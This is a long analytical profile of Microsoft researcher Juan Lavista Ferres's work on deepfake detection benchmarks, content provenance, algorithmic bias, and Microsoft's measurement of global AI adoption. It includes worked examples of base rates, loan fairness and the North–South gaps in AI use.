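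WITNESS supplied the real cases. It runs a service that lets journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders send suspicious recordings to forensic experts. The experts classify each recording as likely manipulated, likely authentic or inconclusive, for instance when the file is too compressed to judge. Including the inconclusive cases makes the collection more representative than most, since newsrooms receive many such files.

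The collection's creators allow it to be used for testing detectors but not for training them, because a detector trained on the files would get a misleadingly high score. They kept the number of samples per generator small partly to make training on them less useful, but admit that they cannot stop anyone from doing it. In the version published in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in March 2026, they also advise organisations that are buying a detector not to use the collection to judge commercial products (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2026), in *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection*). This advice is sensible but awkward, because buyers are among the people who most need an independent test.

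The 2025 paper describes the files but does not rank detectors on them. Results from elsewhere suggest that the lab's 95 percent would not hold for deepfakes found online. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that had circulated on 88 websites in 52 languages. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates fakes from real files, the leading open-source models scored 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. In *The DeepSpeak Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) found that leading detectors failed on their new set of deepfakes unless retrained.

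Another limitation of the lab's collection is that almost all of its 50,000 files are fakes, and the authentic ones come from WITNESS's cases. The collection can be used to measure how many fakes a detector catches, but a program that labeled every file fake would score very well on it. Measuring how often a detector mislabels authentic files as fake, an error that may matter more to a newsroom, would require adding many more authentic files.

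### What a warning is worth to a newsroom

Suppose a newsroom receives 10,000 files, and 1 percent of them are fake. Its detector has 95 percent sensitivity, so it catches 95 of the 100 fakes. It also has 95 percent specificity, so it wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,900 real files, or 495. Only about 16 percent of the 590 flagged files are fake, so an editor who called every flagged file a deepfake would be wrong about five times out of six.

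The detector is the same in every row of this table, and only the share of fakes changes.

| Share of files that are fake | Fakes flagged | Real files flagged | Share of flagged files that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 95 | 495 | 16 percent |
| 10 percent | 950 | 450 | 68 percent |
| 50 percent | 4,750 | 250 | 95 percent |

Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more fakes. Catching all 100 fakes in the first row would raise the share of flagged files that are fake from 16 to just 17 percent. Raising specificity from 95 to 99.9 percent would cut the false alarms from 495 to about 10 and raise that share to roughly 90 percent.

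A newsroom should therefore treat a flag as a reason to phone the source and look for other footage of the same event. Detectors are more useful on files that someone already has reason to doubt, because a larger share of those are fake. But these are often the compressed, low-quality recordings that detectors handle worst. Running a second detector helps less than one might hope, because detectors trained on similar examples tend to make the same mistakes.

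A clean result is more reassuring in this example, since only 5 of the 9,410 cleared files are fake. But this assumes nobody chose the fakes for their ability to evade the detector. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) describe a paradox in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report with Lavista Ferres among its 12 authors. People trust a detector more as it improves, so the fakes it misses do the most damage.

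The report gives a speculative estimate that the lab's detectors could reach about 95 percent accuracy, but only for known generators and when nobody has altered the file to fool them. In the lab's experiments, one kind of deliberate attack succeeded 41 percent of the time against an ordinary detector, and 2 percent of the time after the team trained the detector on such attacks. Young and colleagues expect this training to stop less sophisticated attackers.

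They also recommend giving detectors only to trusted partners, limiting how often each partner can use them and hiding the confidence scores, so that attackers cannot learn a detector's weaknesses by trial and error. These limits make sense as security, but Sam Gregory, the executive director of WITNESS, complains that detection tools are neither available to nor built for the people who need them most (Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025)). The tools work less well outside English and for people whom the training data leave out. A small newsroom that is not a trusted partner would have only the free tools, which are generally the weakest.

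### Proving that real footage is real

Detectors look for signs of forgery, while provenance is verifiable information about where a file came from and how it was changed. The main provenance standard comes from C2PA, an industry coalition that Microsoft co-founded in 2021. Under this standard, a camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made or edited the file, computes a short code from the file's contents, and secures both with a digital signature. If anyone later changes the picture or the record, the signature no longer matches.

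A valid signature does not depend on a guess about what fakes look like, so the newsroom calculation does not apply to it. It shows who vouches for a file and that nobody has altered the file since it was signed. It does not show that the content is true, and readers still have to decide whether to trust the signer.

Provenance records are easy to lose. A screenshot removes the record, and some social media sites strip it from uploaded pictures. Young and colleagues therefore recommend adding an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the picture itself that a checking tool can use to find the original record. Most files carry no signature at all, and a missing signature proves nothing. People who make deceptive fakes with freely available models will not label them, so the report treats detectors as the main defence against those fakes.

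The case for provenance is much stronger for genuine footage, because better deepfakes make it easier to deny a true recording. In one case Gregory described, which WITNESS's experts examined, a politician dismissed leaked recordings as AI, but they turned out to be real. In another, a military leader seemed to call over a walkie-talkie for the bombing of civilians, and the experts could not establish whether the recording was genuine. Gregory said the last thing he wants is for people to be sceptical of everything, because "it'll be exploited by people in power."

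A detector is poor protection against such a denial. Even a correct result of "probably real" leaves room for doubt, and one false alarm gives the politician an argument. Young and colleagues conclude that only a digital signature on the original offers trustworthy protection against claims that a real file is fake.

Attackers can also use provenance to discredit genuine content. Jessica Young, who co-chaired the study, gave the example of a genuine photograph of a stadium crowd that rival fans call fake. If somebody uses AI to make a trivial edit to a person in the corner, current methods may label the whole picture as AI-generated (Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*). The report proposes showing viewers which part of a picture has changed.

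The people who would benefit most from signed footage may be the last to get it. According to the report, a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance unless it has secure hardware built in. Someone filming an attack on civilians may have an old phone and no signal. They may also have good reason to hide their identity, and Gregory warns that a carelessly designed provenance system could become another means of surveillance.

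### Which remedies are his own?

Lavista Ferres has personally promoted shared testing of detectors. He also co-authored the quiz paper, which concludes that watermarks and content credentials (C2PA's signed records) are necessary, along with detectors for files that lack them. The 2026 report, which he also co-authored, makes more detailed recommendations, but it came from the office of Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, so it is weaker evidence of Lavista Ferres's own priorities. The Decoder noted in *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* that it was unclear whether Microsoft would follow the recommendations in its own products.

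Around the time the quiz appeared, Microsoft president Brad Smith asked the US Congress to pass a deepfake fraud statute, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft wants you to get better at AI detection*. Lavista Ferres does not seem to have said publicly whether he supports one.

Lavista Ferres's silence on the law matters most for nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of women, which Gregory considers the most widespread abuse. Detectors and signatures do little to help the victim, because such a picture can humiliate her even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Gregory wants clear legal limits on what people may make and share.

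## Bias and unequal access, 2024 to 2026

AI can treat people unfairly even when nobody intends it to, a problem known as algorithmic bias. Lavista Ferres explains it with two examples, one about skin cancer and one about bank loans.

### Skin cancer and bank loans

Models that detect skin cancer learn from pictures of moles, most of which show white patients. Lavista Ferres told Gordon that white people are more prone to the disease and more likely to get treatment for it. A model trained on their data works well only for them, and is likely to miss cancers or raise false alarms in other patients. His remedy is to decide whom a model is for before building it, and then to pay for data that represent those people. By that rule, the lab's eye-disease model should be tested again before it is used far from Mexico and Argentina, where it was studied.

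Collecting such data may be slow because melanoma is rare in people with dark skin, but it is clear what to collect. The loan example is harder because, as Lavista Ferres put it, "data that is accurate and complete can still be unfair." Disposable income, the money people have left after taxes, predicts whether they repay a loan. A bank cannot observe disposable income directly, but it can observe race, and because disposable income varies by race, a model could use race as a stand-in. He said such a model would have predictive power and be "completely unfair".

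For example, suppose 1,000 people from each of two racial groups apply for loans, and 700 in group A and 500 in group B have enough disposable income. In both groups, 95 percent of the people with enough income repay, as do 75 percent of the rest. Overall, 89 percent of group A and 85 percent of group B will repay. A bank that knows only race and wants a repayment rate of at least 87 percent will lend to everyone in group A and nobody in group B. It will reject 500 people in group B who each have a 95 percent chance of repaying, and lend to 300 in group A who each have a 75 percent chance.

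Every record in this example is correct, and nobody is missing from the data. Adding millions more records of the same kind would only make the bank more certain of the 89 and 85 percent figures. Deleting the race column may not help either, because a model can often infer race from an address or surname.

If a bank could measure disposable income, it would no longer need to consider race, and would lend to 700 people in group A and 500 in group B. Some people would call that fair because it treats applicants with the same means alike. Others would object that the bank still approves fewer people in group B, perhaps because of past discrimination in pay. More data cannot settle that disagreement. Lavista Ferres told Gordon that "we need to understand how a fair system works", but he did not say which of these ideas of fairness he prefers.

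### Electricity, then the internet, then AI

Even a fair AI model does not help people who cannot access it. Lavista Ferres told Impakter that intelligence is spread roughly equally around the world but opportunities are not. He described what people need as a pyramid in which electricity comes first and affordable internet access comes next. AI depends on both, and more than 700 million people still lack electricity 150 years after its invention.

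Lavista Ferres has said that AI is great "as long as you have access." On Microsoft's WorkLab podcast, he said that language models could help with the digital divide by making computers easier and more natural to use. He is not a native English speaker and uses AI every day to edit his writing. Friends of his with impaired vision use it to make sense of their surroundings. He also predicts that people will program computers in plain language, which could help those who cannot code.

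Nearly four billion people lack the basics for taking part in the AI economy, according to Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025). Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares the Global North and the Global South, its groupings of mainly richer and mainly poorer economies, at each level of the pyramid and adds a level for digital skills.

| Share of people with | Global North | Global South |
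|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1 percent | 88.9 percent |
| Internet access | 90.1 percent | 65.7 percent |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1 percent | 48.2 percent |
| Recent use of generative AI (ages 15 to 64) | 27.5 percent | 15.4 percent |

Lavista Ferres puts the barriers in the right order, but the second, lack of internet access, excludes the most people. In the Global South, about 11 percent of people have no electricity, and another 23 percent have electricity but no internet.

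Internet access explains only part of the difference in AI use. Dividing the last row by the second shows that about 31 percent of connected people in the North use AI, compared with 23 percent in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and 23 percent of its connected people still used AI, about 21 percent of its population would use it. That would close a little under half of the 12-point gap, and probably less, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer than those already connected.

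### How Microsoft counts AI users

The figures for AI use come from a measure that Lavista Ferres and four colleagues at the lab designed. Microsoft calls it AI diffusion, and it is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation.

The researchers start with Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share usage data, and leave out anyone active for less than 90 minutes a month. They then count the share of remaining users who visited any of 19 AI services, including competitors to Microsoft's own, such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. In countries where unusually few people share data, they blend the result with the global average.

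Misra and colleagues next estimate how many people have a computer. They count active Windows devices, scale the number up to account for Windows' market share, and divide by the working-age population. They convert the result to a factor that starts at 0.1 for the country with the fewest computers per person. Finally, they estimate AI use on phones from each country's ratio of phone to computer web traffic and subtract an allowance for people who use both.

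Suppose 30 percent of a country's computer users use AI and the country's access factor is 0.15. Multiplying the two gives 4.5 percent of the population. If phones carry twice as much web traffic as computers, the method adds 9 percent for phones and subtracts 0.4 percent for the overlap, for a total of 13.1 percent.

Microsoft's 2026 report lists internet access among the adjustments, but Misra and colleagues leave it out of this formula. They use it only to calculate a separate figure, the share of people with internet access who use AI.

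The method is weakest where people rely on phones. Misra and colleagues assume that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide the rest of their browsing. Use of an assistant built into a messaging app does not appear in Windows data. Where a country's ratio of phone to computer traffic is more than 1.8 times the regional average, the researchers use the regional average instead. If the ratio in the example were four and the regional average were two, the estimate would stay at 13.1 percent, whereas the country's own ratio would give 21.7 percent.

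The minimum factor of 0.1 has the opposite effect. Misra and colleagues added it because estimates for countries with very few computers would otherwise be unrealistically low. The published level for the poorest countries therefore depends partly on a number the team chose.

Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have no estimate of their own and are assigned their region's average. In the 2025 paper, Nigeria, Ghana and Niger all have the same figure, 8.71 percent, although Ghana's income per person is more than three times Niger's. In January 2026 Lavista Ferres told Tools and Weapons that Nigeria has more births a year than Europe and that such countries will matter more and more. His measure cannot yet distinguish Nigeria from its neighbours, a problem much like that of a skin-cancer model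 trained on too few pictures of dark skin.

These weaknesses also affect the paper's most hopeful finding. In 15 countries with little internet access, an average of 23 percent of connected people used AI, compared with 20 percent in the other countries that have their own estimates. Misra and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is access rather than demand. But dividing by a small online population magnifies any overestimate of AI use. In the full table, Burundi, which has only a regional average, is listed at 55 percent of connected people, ahead of Norway and France.

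Outside checks on the ranking by Misra and colleagues are limited. They compare it with World Bank data on visits to ChatGPT and find general agreement among several countries with high use but large differences among small countries. They also note that searches for "ChatGPT" are relatively common in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal and Pakistan, which suggests interest but does not measure use.

Direct surveys of AI use are scarce outside the United States, and those in the United States suggest that Microsoft's measure is too low. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that nearly 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024. Microsoft's estimate for the United States the following year was 26.3 percent. Different definitions of a user may explain some of the gap, but a gap that large in a country with plentiful data is a reason to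 treat the figures for poor countries as rough.

### Is the gap widening?

Microsoft has published four sets of figures for the North and South. The first three come from its own reports. It released the fourth on 21 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The numbers given here for the fourth set come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

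| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 percent | 13.1 percent | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 percent | 14.1 percent | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 percent | 15.4 percent | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 percent | 16.2 percent | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Press accounts of the September report differ on the rate for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the highest in the world. The Chinese site 凤凰网 gives 70.1 percent, which was the first-quarter figure. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, gives 73.3 percent, though the two sites give the same figure for the North. The higher number is almost certainly right, because *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) reports that the country extended its lead over Singapore, and at 70.1 percent that lead would have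 shrunk.

The gap in AI use between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft describes, but the ratio has barely changed. Over the whole period, use grew by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South, and the gap widened because the North started from a higher level. In the latest quarter, use grew slightly faster in the South, by 5.2 percent against 4.7, although rounding could account for the difference.

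Both descriptions are true, but each can mislead. The gap in percentage points is how many more people out of every hundred have started using AI in the North, which matters if early use brings lasting advantages. But the gap would widen for a while even if the South were following the same path a few years behind. Proportional growth can make small changes look large. AI use in Laos grew by 31 percent, one of the fastest increases in the world, but this meant a rise from about 6 percent of the population to about 8 percent.

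Most AI users appear to live in the South, which neither description shows. Microsoft's world figure of 18.8 percent implies that about four fifths of working-age people live there. If so, the South has roughly two thirds of the world's AI users and about two thirds of those who have started since early 2025.

In January 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested to Lavista Ferres that "at this rate, another year or so" might bring the North to twice the South's level, and Lavista Ferres answered that this "will likely happen". But the North had just gained 1.8 points and the South 1.0, and if those gains had continued, the ratio would have approached 1.8 and never reached two. At the first quarter's faster pace, it would have reached two in about four years, but at the second quarter's pace it would have fallen. Lavista Ferres also predicted that the gap would keep growing, and so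 far it has, measured in points.

Lavista Ferres could still be right about the ratio in the long run. He told Smith that growth will eventually stop in many countries in the South, because the remaining non-users have no electricity or internet. The figures so far show no such ceiling. The measure might also miss faster growth in the South if people there are adopting AI mainly on phones.

### What South Korea did

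South Korea is Lavista Ferres's main example of a country that moved up. Its rate rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later, and its rank from 25th to 12th.

On Tools and Weapons, Lavista Ferres gave several reasons for AI use in South Korea. The government invests in AI and talks about it often, which he thinks builds trust, and schools and universities teach it. Early versions of ChatGPT were poor in Korean, but OpenAI's later GPT-4o was much better. GPT-4o could also turn photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, which became a craze in many countries. He said such crazes usually fade elsewhere, but people in South Korea kept using AI and found other uses for it. The Decoder reports that the government also announced $1.2 billion for AI education.

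All of this happened at about the same time, so it is hard to know what mattered most. Microsoft's explanations also differ, since its 2026 report links the jump in late 2025 to GPT-5, a still later model. In Japan, use of AI has grown by a third or more since mid-2025, after the models' accuracy in Japanese on one standard test rose from about 50 percent with GPT-3.5 to about 80 percent with GPT-4o. Yet use in Japan was still only 24.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Good models in the local language seem to help a lot, but they do not seem to be enough on their own.

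South Korea also had near-universal electricity and internet access before this began. Its success supports spending on skills and languages in countries that already have these lower levels of the pyramid, but it is weak evidence of what would work in Burundi.

Lavista Ferres recommends continued investment in electricity and affordable internet for poorer countries. He told Smith that teaching people to use AI should cost much less than teaching them to code, which makes it a realistic aim for governments with little money. He also worries about a shortage of experts. He told Impakter that most AI specialists work in finance or technology, and that charities and governments struggle to hire them. He hopes that within a few years medical schools will train doctors in AI.

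Price also affects access. According to Lavista Ferres, DeepSeek, the free Chinese model, has a share of more than 20 percent in many African countries and probably had none a year earlier. Misra and colleagues found that the rate of AI use in China rose from 8 to 20 percent after the model's release in January 2025. Making a good model free may improve access more in the short run than a training programme.

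### Microsoft's interest and the public's

Microsoft makes money when more people use AI. Its cloud business, which rents out computing power and sells AI services, brought in more than $214 billion in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft's AI buildout* (Hess, 2026). Revenue at Azure, the main part of that business, grew by 48 percent in the following quarter, The Irish Times reported in *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026). Microsoft also produces the ranking that shows governments they are behind. Smith recounted that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had seen the data and asked him how the country could climb from 14th place. Smith advised him to invest in skills above all else. That may be good advice, but it would also mean that taxpayers pay to train Microsoft's future customers.

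Microsoft's commercial interest is more likely to affect what it chooses to measure than to make its numbers false. A company that sells AI has little reason to ask when people would be better off without it, and ranking countries by adoption encourages governments to treat more use as success in itself. The lab has published its method and its estimates for each country, and it counts people who use only a competitor's product. But outsiders cannot check the underlying Windows data, and the survey of Americans suggests that an independent check is needed.

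Use is also a poor guide to benefit. The measure counts a teenager who made one cartoon of a friend and an engineer who works with AI all day as one user each. Most of the people Lavista Ferres's own projects are meant to help don't count as users, including premature babies whose sight doctors save after an AI screening and Amazon villagers whose forest a monitoring system protects. A country could gain a great deal from AI in a few hospitals and ministries and still rank near the bottom for use.

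Smith argues from history that the countries that grow most over decades are those that use a general-purpose technology across the economy, whether or not they invented it. This is plausible for electricity, but the lab's data are not yet enough to confirm it for AI. AI use correlates strongly with income per person (0.83) in those data, but rich countries can afford more of any technology, and the formula for AI use includes the number of computers in a country. As an example of AI's benefits, Smith cited Abu Dhabi's ambulance service, which he said uses AI to reach patients faster and take them to a hospital with a free bed. He did not give response times from before and after the service adopted AI.

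Microsoft accepts part of this criticism. In May 2026 it wrote that "no single metric is perfect" and that its AI Economy Institute, which Lavista Ferres directs, is studying which kinds of adoption best advance scientific discovery and productivity. For the countries at the bottom of the table, measuring effects on health and schooling would be at least as useful.
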